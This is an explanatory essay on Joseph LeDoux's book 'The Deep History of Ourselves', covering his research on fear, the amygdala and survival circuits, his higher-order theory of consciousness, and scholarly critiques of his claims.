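# Joseph LeDoux's "The Deep History of Ourselves": survival behavior, cognition and the late arrival of consciousness

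## What the book is and how LeDoux came to write it

*The Deep History of Ourselves* is a 2019 book by the American neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux. It traces behavior from the first living cells to human beings, and its main claim is that behavior is much older than the mind. Bacteria move toward useful chemicals and away from harmful ones without a nervous system or feelings. LeDoux argues that conscious experience arrived billions of years after behavior began and does not drive most of the behavior that keeps an organism alive.

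The claim is most contentious when applied to emotion. LeDoux thinks that the sight of a bear sets off two processes in the brain, one that produces the running and the pounding heart, and another that produces the feeling of fear. He thinks people believe they run because they are afraid since the two so often occur together. In *Human Emotions Are Personal Narratives* (2019), the magazine Nautilus asked LeDoux which single idea readers should keep from the book, and he chose this one.

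The word "consciousness" has two senses here that are easy to confuse. Creature consciousness is being awake and responsive to stimuli. In *As soon as there was life, there was danger*, a paper that retraces the path to the book, LeDoux (2022) attributes it to every animal whose body has a left and a right side, including worms, flies and people. Conscious experience, which philosophers also call subjective experience or phenomenal consciousness, is a state that feels like something to the one who is in it. In *The hatching of consciousness*, the philosopher Jonathan Birch (2021) confirms that LeDoux uses the term in this standard sense. A fly that dodges a hand is conscious in the first sense, but whether the near miss feels like anything to the fly is a separate question. In the book's subtitle, which ends with the words "How We Got Conscious Brains", LeDoux means the second sense.

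Two brain regions also recur throughout the book. The amygdala, a small region deep in each temporal lobe, helps detect threats and control the body's responses to them. The prefrontal cortex, the front part of the brain's outer layer, is central to planning and working memory, the short-term store that holds information in use. In LeDoux's theory, it also has the leading role in consciousness.

### The split-brain patient

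LeDoux came to neuroscience by accident. He grew up in a small town in Louisiana's Cajun country and took two business degrees. He told the science writer John Horgan (2026), in *Brain Explorer Rethinks Consciousness*, that he signed up for a psychology class called "Learning and Motivation" in 1972, near the end of a master's in marketing. He expected the class to be useful for marketing, but it was about rat brains and memory. Most graduate programs rejected him. Stony Brook, on Long Island, accepted him, and there he met Michael Gazzaniga, an expert on split-brain patients.

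Split-brain patients are people whose surgeons have cut the corpus callosum, the thick band of fibers joining the two halves of the brain, to stop epileptic seizures from spreading. After the operation, each hemisphere can take in information that the other lacks. In most people only the left hemisphere speaks, so it had been hard to find out what, if anything, the right one experienced. LeDoux's doctoral research dealt mostly with one patient, a boy known as P.S., who had the operation in January 1976 and whose right hemisphere was unusually good with language. It could not talk, but it could understand speech and writing and spell out answers with Scrabble letters.

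LeDoux, Wilson and Gazzaniga (1977) used this in *A Divided Mind*. P.S. stared at a dot on a screen while a projector flashed words to one side of it for 100 to 150 milliseconds, so that only the opposite hemisphere received them. The examiner asked a question aloud with its key words missing, then flashed those words to the right hemisphere. To "Who are you?" P.S. spelled "Paul". Asked what job he would pick, he spelled "automobile race", though in speech he regularly said draftsman. The team also had each hemisphere rate sixteen words in two sessions about a month apart. In the first, the scale ran from good to bad, and the right hemisphere's ratings were consistently more negative than the left's. P.S. was hard to manage that day. In the second, which used a partly different list, each hemisphere rated how much he liked the words. The two gave twelve of the words identical ratings, and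 P.S. was calm that day.

The paper concluded that each half of P.S.'s brain had a sense of self and its own way of valuing things. It also proposed that some of the richer aspects of mental life might require a rich linguistic system, since the right hemispheres of other split-brain patients had shown little language and no evidence of consciousness. One patient is weak evidence for that, and the paper acknowledged that the connection might be spurious. Also, the most striking test required the patient to spell his answers, so a right hemisphere without language would have failed it whether or not it was conscious. Studies of animals face the same problem, because animals cannot report anything in words.

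A different finding from this work stayed with LeDoux longest. The researchers would prompt the right hemisphere to do something and then ask the patient why he had done it. The left hemisphere, which controlled speech, had not started the action and had no access to the reason for it, but it gave an explanation anyway. In Gazzaniga's best-known illustration, which he describes on a page hosted by The Planetary Society, a split-brain patient looks at two pictures at once. The left hemisphere sees a chicken claw and the right sees a snow scene. Each hand then points to a matching picture, the right to a chicken and the left to a shovel. When asked to explain, the patient says that the claw goes with the chicken and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

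LeDoux and Gazzaniga took this to be an ordinary habit of the human mind that the surgery had exposed. They thought that everyone's brain produces much of their behavior nonconsciously, and that people maintain a sense of being a single agent by supplying reasons afterwards. This was a large generalization from split-brain patients with long histories of epilepsy, and LeDoux acknowledged to Horgan that some would see the patients' stories as a way of coping with a neurological deficit. But it led him to pursue the hypothesis that emotional reactions might be among the behaviors that the brain produces nonconsciously and people explain afterwards.

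### From rat circuits to the "fear center"

Tools for studying the living human brain were crude in the late 1970s, so LeDoux turned to rats. He wanted to map how information travels from the senses, through the brain, to an emotional response, and did not expect to study the rats' feelings. Reviewers rejected his first grant application on the grounds that neuroscientists do not study emotion, as he recalled in the Cognitive Neuroscience Society's *From an Outsider to a Champion for the Cognitive Neuroscience of Emotion* (2026). He got funding by describing the same work as research on learning.

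He used Pavlovian conditioning. A rat hears a harmless tone just before a mild shock, and after a few pairings the tone alone makes it freeze and raises its blood pressure. LeDoux's laboratory and a handful of others worked out the brain circuit behind this response by tracing nerve fibers, destroying small areas and recording from cells in freely moving animals. Signals about the tone enter the amygdala at its lateral nucleus and leave from its central nucleus for the regions that control the body. The connections in the lateral nucleus change as the animal learns, and changes elsewhere in the circuit depend on this.

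In *The Emotional Brain* (1996), LeDoux described the amygdala as an "implicit" processor, one that works without consciousness, and attributed the conscious feeling of fear to the cortex. Readers forgot this distinction. The "amygdala fear center" appeared in novels, films, self-help books and cartoons, on tee-shirts and, LeDoux reports, even on essential oils. Hosts introduced him at lectures as the man who had discovered how the amygdala makes people feel afraid, though he had never believed that it does. He accepts some of the blame and told Nautilus that he had been "a little sloppy with the language".

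Scientists also used the word "fear" in different senses. Many who studied conditioning came from behaviorism, the school that had banned subjective experience from psychology, and they used the word for a physiological state linking a threat to a defensive response. Others, who rejected behaviorism, meant the feeling and located it in deep brain structures such as the amygdala, in both rats and people. LeDoux agreed with the behaviorists about what the amygdala does, and with their opponents that the feeling is real and worth studying. Outsiders assumed that everyone meant the feeling.

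### The 2012 change of terms

By the late 1990s, somewhat frustrated with the field, LeDoux had moved toward the molecular biology of memory. An invitation to spend a term at Oxford in 2006 led him back to studying consciousness, and in 2012 he published "Rethinking the Emotional Brain" in the journal *Neuron*. In it he proposed that researchers reserve the word "fear" for the conscious feeling and call the circuit running through the amygdala a "defensive survival circuit", one of several that serve basic needs such as feeding, fluid balance and reproduction. In later papers he also recommended replacing the term "fear conditioning" with "threat conditioning".

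LeDoux argues for the new vocabulary because, if researchers call the circuit a fear circuit, readers will suppose that a feeling of fear arises in it and makes the animal freeze. He holds instead that the senses send information about a threat along separate paths, to the amygdala for the bodily response and to the cortex, where it contributes to a conscious state. His main evidence that the bodily response can occur without the conscious state comes from experiments in which people react bodily to threats they do not consciously see.

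A reader can accept the new names without accepting all of this theory. "Defensive survival circuit" describes what the circuit has been shown to do and leaves open whether its activity also feels like anything. The claim that the feeling comes from the cortex is a further thesis that needs its own evidence.

LeDoux told Horgan that he had expected colleagues to ignore the part about conscious feeling, but that resistance to the new name surprised him, since the field already used "defense" and "fear" interchangeably. Michael Fanselow and Zachary Pennington, replying to a later paper by LeDoux and the psychiatrist Daniel Pine, warned that so much emphasis on subjective experience would return psychiatry to its dark ages. LeDoux believes nearly the reverse, that drugs chosen because they calm frightened animals may ease a patient's bodily symptoms but not change the feelings that led the patient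 to seek help. The terminology has since become more widely accepted, and in 2020 a philosophy journal published an article titled "The New LeDoux". He appreciated it but pointed out that only the words were new, since his work had distinguished conscious from nonconscious processes for decades.

After LeDoux had separated detecting danger from feeling fear, he could ask how old the detection of danger was. Amygdala circuits exist throughout the vertebrates. Flies have no amygdala, but they have other circuits for freezing, and single-celled organisms withdraw from harm without any circuits. He concluded that danger must be as old as life. He admits this will seem obvious to anyone who has worked on evolution, but it was a revelation to someone trained on mammals. He wrote *The Deep History of Ourselves* to pursue the idea.

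### How the book is built

The book has 66 short chapters in fifteen parts, between a prologue and an epilogue. The table of contents, as Barnes & Noble reproduces it, divides the story like this:

| Parts | Chapters | First page | Matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 1–10 | 9 | The tree of life; what behavior is and how it serves survival |
| 3–4 | 11–22 | 53 | The origin of life, single cells, sex, the first multicellular organisms |
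| 5–7 | 23–36 | 107 | The first animals, neurons, vertebrates and mammals |
| 8 | 37–41 | 179 | The vertebrate brain, and older theories about it and about emotion |
| 9–11 | 42–50 | 203 | Cognition and the brain circuits that support it |
| 12–14 | 51–61 | 263 | Consciousness, its relation to memory, and the minds of other animals |
| 15 | 62–66 | 337 | Emotion as a kind of conscious experience |

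Much of the book's argument depends on when life and neurons first appeared. In *Tracing the origins of consciousness*, a review of the book, the philosopher and psychologist Jorge Morales (2023) gives the dates as about 3.7 billion years ago for the first living organism and about 600 million years ago for the first neurons. On those figures, life existed without neurons for more than four fifths of its history.

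LeDoux's argument has three layers. Every living thing engages in survival behavior, which is action that helps it stay alive or reproduce. Cognition, in the definition Morales quotes, is the ability to "form representations and use them to guide behavior". It can occur without consciousness, and LeDoux finds good evidence of it only in mammals and birds. Conscious experience comes last, and LeDoux explains it with a higher-order theory, on which a mental state is conscious only if the system represents itself as being in that state.

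Birch calls "deep history" a slightly misleading name for the early parts of the project. By his count, LeDoux covers about four billion years in 260 pages before reaching subjective experience, and those pages trace the preconditions of the human brain, not early forms of experience. The table of contents supports this, although the "chapter 12" where Birch says experience first appears is Part 12, which begins with chapter 51. Consciousness and emotion together take up a little under a third of the text.

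LeDoux would have little reason to disagree. He writes in the book that the evolutionary past of human consciousness is "shallow rather than deep", and he titled Part 14 "The Shallows". The deep history is that of survival behavior, and he uses the long opening to show how much of it organisms managed without anything that deserves to be called a mind. His working rule, that scientists should presume behavior to be nonconscious until someone proves otherwise, relies heavily on that history.

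### Reception

Viking published the book on 27 August 2019. Early reviewers agreed that it was learned but disagreed about how readable it was. Publishers Weekly, in its review of *The Deep History of Ourselves* (2019), called it "sprawling, sometimes indigestible", quoted a sentence about the inputs to the lateral prefrontal cortex as an example, and predicted that the presentation would put off all but the most devoted lay readers. Kirkus Reviews, in its review of *The Deep History of Ourselves* (2019), called it "dense but expert" and preferred the first half, which it considered a superb overview of evolution. *Booklist* found the treatment "refreshingly lucid" in a starred review quoted on Penguin Random House's page for *The Deep History of Ourselves* (2019). The book made the longlist for the PEN/E.O. Wilson Literary Science Writing Award.

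A fellow neuroscientist reviewed *The Deep History of Ourselves* (2019) for *Nature* in August 2019, and a reader excerpted the review on the book's Goodreads page. The reviewer admired the book but described it as "a curated tour" of what one distinguished scientist believes to be important and true. The reviewer added that LeDoux covers many debated topics without indicating that they are debated, so every scientist would probably find something to dispute. That warning is fair, especially for the later chapters, where LeDoux stops summarizing other people's biology and argues for his own theory. Several Goodreads readers also noticed the change and complained that the book read like two books in one.

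The main scholarly discussion of the book is a 2023 symposium in the journal *Philosophical Psychology*. In his contribution, also titled *The Deep History of Ourselves*, LeDoux (2023) summarized the book and insisted that the differences between humans and other animals do not make humans superior. Morales, reviewing the book in the same issue, praised its history and its theory of consciousness, but thought LeDoux too quick to treat behavior as nonconscious and too reluctant to attribute minds to other animals.

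## Survival behavior without a mind

Every organism has to obtain energy, keep its fluids in balance, avoid harm and reproduce. LeDoux calls these universal survival requirements, and his argument starts from the fact that organisms without neurons meet all of them. These organisms include bacteria, which escape harmful molecules by tumbling away, and protozoa, single-celled organisms that share an ancestor with animals.

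Some protozoa also learn. Researchers reported conditioning paramecia in 1979, and protozoa carry some of the genes that animals use to change the connections between neurons during learning. LeDoux is cautious about this evidence. Shared genes do not prove a shared function, and he says that learning in bacteria is not well established. One paper he cites describes a Pavlovian-like circuit that scientists programmed into *E. coli*, which is no evidence that wild bacteria have one. Morales is more doubtful, and notes that it is contentious whether anything without a nervous system can learn or remember in the proper sense. But LeDoux's argument depends only on how these organisms behave, not on whether they learn.

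LeDoux thinks behavior is not basically a psychological capacity. Anything that moves ends up closer to some objects and farther from others, and a cell that ends up closer to food and farther from poison is more likely to survive, without needing to feel hunger or fear. People find this hard to keep in mind. Herbert Spencer Jennings, who studied protozoa in the early 1900s, remarked that if the amoeba were a large animal, people would at once credit it with pleasure, pain and hunger.

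Arthur Reber and František Baluška, who wrote a commentary for the 2023 symposium on the book, are known for their theory that sentience began with the first cells and that all life has some form of it. If they are right, there has never been survival behavior without a mind. LeDoux argues against such views that chemistry and movement already explain what a bacterium does, so a feeling would add nothing to the explanation. This is a good reason not to attribute fear to bacteria, but it does not prove that they lack it. LeDoux himself holds that behavior is a poor guide to experience, which makes it a poor basis for denying experience too.

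### What animals inherited

LeDoux was at first inclined to think that animals had inherited their defensive, feeding and reproductive behavior from microbes. He later adopted the weaker idea that organisms share survival requirements but meet them with movements that depend on their bodies. Mammals, for example, may flee by running, flying or swimming. He uses the term "survival circuit" for the set of neural connections through which a particular species meets a requirement. A rat's freezing and a bacterium's tumbling both protect against harm, but the rat did not inherit freezing from bacteria.

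LeDoux can say that danger is as old as life without saying the same of any brain circuit. Even among vertebrates, the age of the amygdala is uncertain. One proposal is that it appeared only after the first fish. Another is that the earliest vertebrates already had a version of it, because the forebrain of the lamprey, a jawless fish from a very old lineage, is very similar to that of other vertebrates. On either account, the survival requirement is ancient. LeDoux thinks biologists should look for the physiology that persisted from cells to animals and allowed each new kind of body to keep meeting such requirements.

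Morales objects that the book sometimes describes features as "added to organisms incrementally", when evolution also transforms existing features. The way an animal with a nervous system solves a problem may therefore not trace back to the way a cell without one solved it. LeDoux's distinction between requirements and circuits partly answers this, since he accepts that animals did not inherit their defensive movements from microbes. Even with that distinction, if evolution rebuilt the mechanisms, a bacterium's ability to avoid harm without feeling anything reveals little about how a mammal avoids harm, because feeling may have become part of the mammal's mechanisms. The evidence has to come from mammals, and in practice mostly from people, who can report what they feel.

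### Two paths for a threat

On LeDoux's account, information about a threat reaches the amygdala and the cortex by separate routes. The amygdala triggers freezing or flight and the bodily changes that supply energy for them, while the cortex puts together the feeling of fear.

The routes also interact. When the amygdala responds, it raises the brain's arousal, and the body sends back signals about its own state. LeDoux thinks the cortex uses both in producing the feeling of fear, so the amygdala contributes to fear but does not determine it. His account therefore predicts that people can react bodily to a threat without feeling afraid, and can feel afraid without an amygdala, although losing it may well change what they feel.

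### Reacting to threats without seeing them

Researchers can hide a threat from a person by backward masking, in which they show a picture very briefly and immediately replace it with another. People then report only the second picture. In one experiment, ten healthy men first learned that a loud burst of noise went with one of two angry faces. The researchers then scanned the men's brains while showing them an angry face for 30 milliseconds, followed by a neutral face for 45 milliseconds. The men had to press a button whenever an angry face appeared. They detected none of the masked angry faces, but detected every angry face when it came after the neutral one.

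The men's bodies still responded differently to the two masked faces, though the men had not reported seeing either. Their skin conductance, which rises with sweating, averaged 0.61 microsiemens for the face that had been paired with the noise and 0.47 for the other. The right amygdala also responded more strongly to the first. So the brain can register that a face has become a threat even when the person does not report seeing it. But the button presses did not measure how the men felt. For evidence on this, LeDoux cites a later study in which healthy participants did not report emotional feelings in response to such stimuli, even when the experimenters pushed them to.

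Critics suspect that people in masking experiments see more than they report. Someone who presses a button only when fairly sure will fail to report faces they glimpsed. *Early Responses to Nonconscious Fear‐Conditioned Faces*, a study of the brain's electrical activity, cites researchers who attribute the amygdala results to such residual awareness. It also points out that animals seem to need the sensory cortex to learn that one signal predicts harm and another does not, which is the distinction the men had learned. The amygdala response is also not entirely reliable. *Subliminal Emotional Faces Elicit Predominantly Right-Lateralized Amygdala Activation*, a meta-analysis of brain-scanning studies, includes one study in which hidden fearful faces activated several other regions but not the amygdala.

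Studies of blindsight avoid some of these doubts. People with blindsight have damage to the primary visual cortex and say they see nothing in part of their visual field, yet they guess correctly about objects there far more often than chance. Morris, DeGelder and colleagues (2001), in *Differential extrageniculostriate and amygdala responses to presentation of emotional faces*, studied G.Y., a 44-year-old man who had been blind on his right side since a car accident at age eight. They showed him fearful and happy faces on either side for a full second each and asked him to judge their sex. He denied seeing any faces on his blind side but judged the sex of 76.5 percent of them correctly, compared with 63.5 percent on his sighted side. When faces appeared on his blind side, the amygdala in both halves of his brain responded more to fearful faces than to happy ones.

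In a second experiment, a burst of noise followed a woman's angry face, but only when the face appeared on G.Y.'s sighted side. His amygdala then responded more to her face than to a man's angry face, even when both appeared on his blind side. Unlike the volunteers in the masking experiment, G.Y. had plenty of time to look. He sometimes sensed that "something happened" on his blind side, so he was not wholly unaware of the faces. The recording of his skin conductance was too noisy to use, so the experiment provided no evidence about sweating or other bodily arousal. The researchers did not report asking him whether he felt afraid.

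Some vision scientists have argued that blindsight is just very poor eyesight. LeDoux, Michel and Lau (2020), in *A little history goes a long way*, reply that it differs in kind from weak vision, because blindsight patients are worse at detecting that something is there than one would expect from how well they guess what it is. Monkeys with surgically confirmed damage to the same part of the visual cortex show a similar pattern, so the patients are unlikely to be relying on surviving scraps of it. This is a good defense of the claim that people can process threats without normal visual awareness, but it leaves open whether an unseen threat can still make a person uneasy.

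### Fear without an amygdala

S.M. is the best-known patient without a working amygdala. Urbach-Wiethe disease, a rare genetic condition, destroyed hers on both sides of the brain. In *The Human Amygdala and the Induction and Experience of Fear*, Feinstein, Adolphs and colleagues (2011) tried to frighten her. She had told them for years that she hated snakes, but in a pet shop she held one for more than three minutes and asked fifteen times to touch the larger, more dangerous ones. She never rated her fear above 2 out of 10. In a haunted house, she walked ahead of a group of strangers, startled an actor dressed as a monster by poking the actor in the head, and rated her fear at zero throughout.

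Over three months of daily life, a handheld computer prompted S.M. 156 times to rate her emotions. She consistently gave "afraid" and "scared" the lowest possible rating, and her highest average rating was for "fearless". People had held her up at knifepoint and gunpoint, and she remembered being upset and angry but not afraid. She felt other emotions normally. Feinstein and colleagues concluded that the amygdala triggers a state of fear, made up of bodily, behavioral and mental changes, and that a person who cannot enter this state cannot feel fear.

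S.M.'s case is awkward for LeDoux. She has normal intelligence and memory, and she knew that the snakes could bite and that most people would find the films she watched frightening. Her cortex had the information it needed to interpret the situation as dangerous, but she felt almost no fear. LeDoux can reply that her cortex lacked the input that the amygdala normally supplies. But then the amygdala matters a great deal to the fear of outside threats, and it is misleading to stress how separate the two paths are.

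Two years later, the same group frightened S.M., who had not felt fear since childhood. She, two other patients with the disease and twelve healthy people inhaled air containing 35 percent carbon dioxide, which produces a feeling of suffocation. All three patients were afraid of suffocating and dying, and they reported more fear and panic than the healthy volunteers, according to Nature's *Researchers scare 'fearless' patients* (2013). LeDoux told the magazine that there was plenty of evidence that the amygdala contributes to responses to threat, but "very little evidence that it generates the conscious experience of fear".

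Carbon dioxide acts directly on the brain as well as on the body, so Khalsa, Feinstein and colleagues (2016), in *Panic Anxiety in Humans with Bilateral Amygdala Lesions*, tested whether it was a special case. They injected the other two patients, who are identical twins, with isoproterenol, a drug that makes the heart race much as adrenaline does. Both twins became more anxious, and one had a full panic attack. Four of fifteen healthy women given the same dose also panicked. The twin who did not panic reported no breathlessness, although all the healthy women did, so she may have been less frightened because she noticed less of what was happening in her body.

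These experiments establish that people can feel fear without an amygdala, as LeDoux predicted, but not that the cortex produces the feeling. Feinstein proposed to look for its source in the brainstem as well as in the insula, a part of the cortex involved in sensing the body. In these patients, feeling and behavior either occurred together or were both absent. S.M. neither felt afraid of the snakes nor kept away from them, while the patients who inhaled carbon dioxide felt terror, gasped and tried to escape. That is what one would expect if a single state of fear included both the feeling and the behavior, and different dangers triggered it through different parts of the brain.

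### Whether the feeling does anything

LeDoux's claim that fear is not what makes people run goes further than any of this evidence. The masking and blindsight experiments measured sweating, brain activity and judgments about faces, not whether people fled. Morales points out that he could eat soup without a spoon, but that does not mean he normally does. Similarly, an animal might be able to escape danger nonconsciously and still use conscious fear when it has it. In the masking experiment, the gap in skin conductance between the two angry faces was more than twice as large when the men could see them. Morales's suggestion would predict this result, but the result does not prove that awareness made the difference, because visible faces are also stronger stimuli in other ways.

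Morales adds that people have strong introspective evidence that their feelings affect what they do. LeDoux distrusts this evidence because split-brain patients have made up reasons for their actions. Those patients show that people can be mistaken about why they acted, but not how often. A person with an intact brain also has access to much more of what led to the action.

### Drugs for anxiety

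LeDoux believes confusing the feeling with the behavior has harmed patients. Drug companies have usually looked for anxiety treatments by giving compounds to rodents and watching whether the animals become less timid. They assumed that rodents and people share a fear circuit that produces both timid behavior and anxious feelings, so a drug that reduced one would reduce the other. But many promising compounds failed in human trials, and those that reached patients sometimes had fewer side effects but worked no better than older drugs. Companies then cut their funding for the research.

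If LeDoux is right that such drugs affect behavior and bodily symptoms more than feelings, this should not have been surprising. He accepts that some drugs make some people feel better, but thinks they may do so indirectly, by calming the body or, with sedatives such as benzodiazepines, by dulling emotion in general.

The history of these drugs, however, is weak evidence for his theory, because compounds that work in rodents also often fail in people with cancer or stroke, and confusing a feeling with a behavior can't explain those failures. Trials that measured patients' avoidance, bodily arousal and felt anxiety separately would test the theory better. LeDoux's account predicts that drugs chosen for their effects on rodents will reduce avoidance and arousal more than felt anxiety.

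Fanselow and Pennington (2018), in *A return to the psychiatric dark ages*, defend the approach that LeDoux wants to replace. They credit decades of progress to the idea that fear emerges when brain and behavioral systems that evolved for defense act together. On that view, a drug that calms those systems treats fear itself, and S.M.'s loss of both caution and felt fear is to be expected. Their warning against LeDoux's emphasis on subjective experience raises a real difficulty. Researchers learn about feelings mainly from what people report, and LeDoux agrees that reports do not always match experience. Rats cannot report feelings, so making feelings the main target of treatment would also reduce what animal research can contribute.

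## How cognition and then consciousness are said to have arisen

LeDoux places cognition, which is the use of internal representations to guide behavior, between survival behavior and conscious experience. An animal with such representations can act on what it remembers or expects, as well as on what it senses. LeDoux thinks cognition can be nonconscious, so on his view evidence that an animal plans is not by itself evidence that it experiences anything.

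### From reflexes to plans

A year before the book came out, LeDoux and the neuroscientist Nathaniel Daw ranked the ways animals respond to danger. Reflexes, such as flinching at a loud noise, are at the bottom. Fixed reaction patterns, such as freezing, come next and are more complex but still automatic. Habits rank above these. An animal has to learn a habit, but then performs it whenever the right stimulus appears, whether or not it still helps.

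Goal-directed actions rank higher, because the animal performs them for a result it expects and wants. It may have learned that the action works, or it may have to figure out something new, as when a person who has always escaped by running is trapped on a riverbank and decides to swim. LeDoux and Daw think such deliberation can be nonconscious or conscious. A conscious feeling of fear motivates a plan to escape only at the top of the ranking. LeDoux therefore believes that feelings do affect behavior, but much less of it than people suppose.

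A habit and a goal-directed action can look identical. To tell them apart, researchers can train a rat to press a lever for food and then let it eat its fill. A rat that still presses as much as before is acting out of habit, while one that presses less was pressing to get the food. LeDoux treats goal-directed action as a mark of basic cognition. In a passage of the book that Morales quotes, he attributes such behavior to mammals and birds and says it has "not been demonstrated in other species".

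LeDoux suggested a reason for this boundary in his next book, *The Four Realms of Existence* (2023). The psychologist Lars-Gunnar Lundh discusses it in a review, *The Four Realms of Existence. A New Theory of Being Human* (2026). Mammals and birds need a lot of food because they are warm-blooded. An animal that can imagine where and when it will find food wastes less effort searching, so the need for food may have driven the evolution of planning. This would explain why planning was useful to mammals and birds, but it isn't evidence that other animals can't plan.

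Morales is surprised that LeDoux leaves out bees and octopuses. Bees navigate in ways that some researchers think require an internal map, and bumblebees can learn an unusual task from other bees and improve on what they saw. Octopuses solve problems flexibly, find their way around, and understand that a hidden object still exists (object permanence).

In *The Four Realms of Existence*, LeDoux counts foraging as cognitive only if the animal uses its map to simulate the results of possible actions. He could answer that a bee might follow a map without doing this. But this test is stricter than the definition in his 2019 book, which counts any use of an internal map to find food as cognition. Early vertebrates would also meet the 2019 definition, since LeDoux writes that they stored spatial representations and used them to navigate and forage. He needs the stricter test to keep the group of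 cognitive animals small, and he would still have to explain what the bumblebees and octopuses did.

### Higher-order theory

When someone looks at an apple, the visual cortex registers its color and shape. On some theories, this is enough for a conscious experience of the apple. On a higher-order theory, the brain must also represent itself as seeing the apple. This higher-order representation does not have to be conscious. If it did, it would need a further representation to make it conscious, and so on without end.

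The theory suits LeDoux because it explains how a brain could process a threat without any experience of it. The brain would represent the threat but not represent itself as perceiving it. LeDoux also cites brain scans in *The Tricky Problem with Other Minds* (2019), an extract from the book. When people can report what a picture shows, their visual cortex and lateral prefrontal cortex, on the outer side of the frontal lobes, are active. When the picture is masked so that they can't report it, only the visual cortex is active.

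Theorists who locate visual experience in the visual cortex think the prefrontal activity in these scans allows people to think and talk about what they see, but does not produce the visual experience itself. The scans are consistent with both views, because the people who saw the picture were also the ones who could report it.

### The layers of LeDoux's model

LeDoux calls his version the multistate hierarchical model. It replaces the "traditional volley" between sensory cortex and lateral prefrontal cortex with a hierarchy of structures, he writes in a passage quoted in Closer to Truth's *LeDoux's Higher-Order Theory of Emotional Consciousness*. His main addition is memory. Without stored knowledge, a person would see a round red shape but not see it as an apple.

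The lowest level consists of the sensory areas and the memory areas of the temporal lobe, including the hippocampus. The sensory areas represent how the apple looks, and the memory areas supply what the person knows about apples. Some of this knowledge consists of schemas, which are bodies of stored memory about a kind of situation or about oneself.

The middle level consists of the insula and areas on the inner wall of the prefrontal cortex, which re-represent the combination of perception and memory. Researchers have also linked these areas to signals from the body, the value of objects and actions, and the self. When the amygdala responds to a threat, they often also re-represent the resulting arousal and bodily changes. LeDoux thinks this extra material distinguishes an emotion from other conscious states.

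At the top, the lateral prefrontal cortex, including the frontal pole at the very front of the brain, re-represents what the middle areas have put together. Much of its input already combines several senses with memory, so it represents meanings more than raw sensations.

LeDoux thinks human awareness needs the top level, but he admits that this is hypothetical and that a higher-order theory could be based on the middle areas instead. The difference matters for animals because monkeys and apes have lateral prefrontal areas, while other mammals have mainly the middle ones, and some circuits in the frontal pole exist only in humans. If the middle level is enough, a rat may have the main structures that consciousness requires.

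### Meeting a snake

LeDoux classifies conscious experience using a scheme from the memory researcher Endel Tulving, who tied each kind of consciousness to a form of memory. Anoetic consciousness goes with procedural memory, which underlies skills and habits. Noetic consciousness goes with semantic memory, a person's store of facts and concepts. Autonoetic consciousness goes with episodic memory, which records events in the person's own life.

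*Transcutaneous Auricular Vagus Nerve Stimulation to Improve Emotional State*, a paper that summarizes LeDoux's theory, illustrates noetic and autonoetic consciousness with the example of a woman who comes across a snake on a path. Semantic memory lets her recognize it as a snake and snakes as dangerous, so she has a noetic awareness of danger. Her experience becomes autonoetic when, through episodic memory, she also understands that the snake could hurt her and fears what might happen.

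Anoetic consciousness is harder to describe because it is at the edge of awareness and people usually overlook it. It includes a background sense of the body and the unspoken feeling that one's thoughts and sensations are one's own. For the woman on the path, it might be a vague tension that she has not yet categorized. LeDoux thinks such states accompany the other two kinds of consciousness and give them what the psychologist William James called "warmth" and "intimacy".

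LeDoux's motto for this is "No self, no fear". The philosopher Felipe Nogueira de Carvalho (2022) explains in *How Shallow is Fear?* that, according to the book, fear requires both a concept of oneself and a concept of fear. On this view, an animal without these concepts can detect a snake, freeze, and perhaps be aware of something dangerous, but it cannot be afraid because it cannot represent itself as the one in danger.

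LeDoux supports this by pointing out that people can fear starving on a mountaintop, receiving a bad diagnosis or losing a job, and that no single innate circuit detects all of these. He concludes that only a person's interpretation of the situation can make them all cases of fear. But this variety shows only that interpretation can set off fear. Many different thoughts could still trigger the same feeling, which might be much older than the thoughts.

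### What language adds

LeDoux does not claim that all consciousness requires language. In the 2022 paper, he allows that mammals may have nonverbal noetic awareness. He also warns against concluding that infants or adults with impaired language lack consciousness just because they cannot report it. He suggests that the invention of language and the growth of the lateral prefrontal cortex may together have made possible the human kinds of consciousness, verbal noetic awareness and autonoetic consciousness.

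LeDoux is stricter about particular emotions. In *The Four Realms of Existence*, he writes that people can feel emotionally aroused without emotion words, but that the words "are required to feel the emotion named by the label". Lundh points out that this rules out fear in infants and animals, and asks whether people also need the right word before they can feel angry, hungry, tired or in pain. Having the word could plausibly help turn vague unease into fear, but it is much less plausible that a baby has to learn the word "pain" before it can feel pain. LeDoux could restrict his rule to emotions such as fear, but he would then need to explain why only some feelings depend on words.

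### Which animals might have which kind

Tulving's scheme also gives LeDoux a way to speculate about other animals. If each kind of consciousness depends on a kind of memory, and each kind of memory depends on certain brain areas, then an animal's brain offers clues to what it might experience. The 2022 paper proposes roughly this sequence:

| Animals | Brain areas involved | Consciousness they might have |
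|---|---|---|
| Early vertebrates | Medial pallium, a forerunner of the hippocampus | Very primitive anoetic awareness |
| Mammals other than primates | Hippocampus and medial prefrontal areas | Richer anoetic awareness and nonverbal noetic awareness |
| Primates other than humans | The same, with lateral prefrontal cortex | More complex nonverbal noetic awareness |
| Humans | Enlarged lateral prefrontal cortex, with language | Verbal noetic and autonoetic consciousness |

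The first row is the most surprising. The medial pallium of early vertebrates received signals about smells and sights. LeDoux suggests that if this region was also connected to an early version of the amygdala, it could have re-represented both, and the animal might have had a faint experience of a smell and of its importance. He calls these ideas "highly speculative".

LeDoux is more cautious in the book. In the extract, he suggests that other primates may have noetic awareness, and that other mammals, if they are conscious at all, may have either a simpler version of it or a noncognitive awareness of the body. Birch quotes a passage that extends nonverbal noetic awareness "maybe even" to birds. By 2022, LeDoux had given anoetic consciousness a definite place in his account and tentatively extended it to the first vertebrates. This means that autonoetic consciousness evolved recently, but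 consciousness in general may not have.

LeDoux revised the scheme again in *The Four Realms of Existence*. According to Lundh, LeDoux suggests there that all mammals may have anoetic feelings, that monkeys and apes may also have noetic consciousness, and that humans and possibly some other great apes may have autonoetic consciousness. He thus no longer attributed noetic awareness to mammals such as rats and dogs, as he had a year earlier, and he allowed that some great apes might have autonoetic consciousness, which the 2019 book reserved for humans. These changes suggest that the anatomy does not settle which animals have which kind of consciousness.

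LeDoux also proposes that each new kind of consciousness gave animals more control over their behavior. Anoetic awareness, for example, may have helped early vertebrates forage and choose actions. If so, consciousness influences behavior in any animal that has it, which makes it harder to presume that its behavior is nonconscious.

### Experience and concepts

The philosopher Ned Block has argued that higher-order theories cannot account for the detail of experience. People can see a million colors but have concepts for only a tiny fraction of them. Birch thinks this objection still stands and complains that the book does not engage with longstanding criticisms of the theory.

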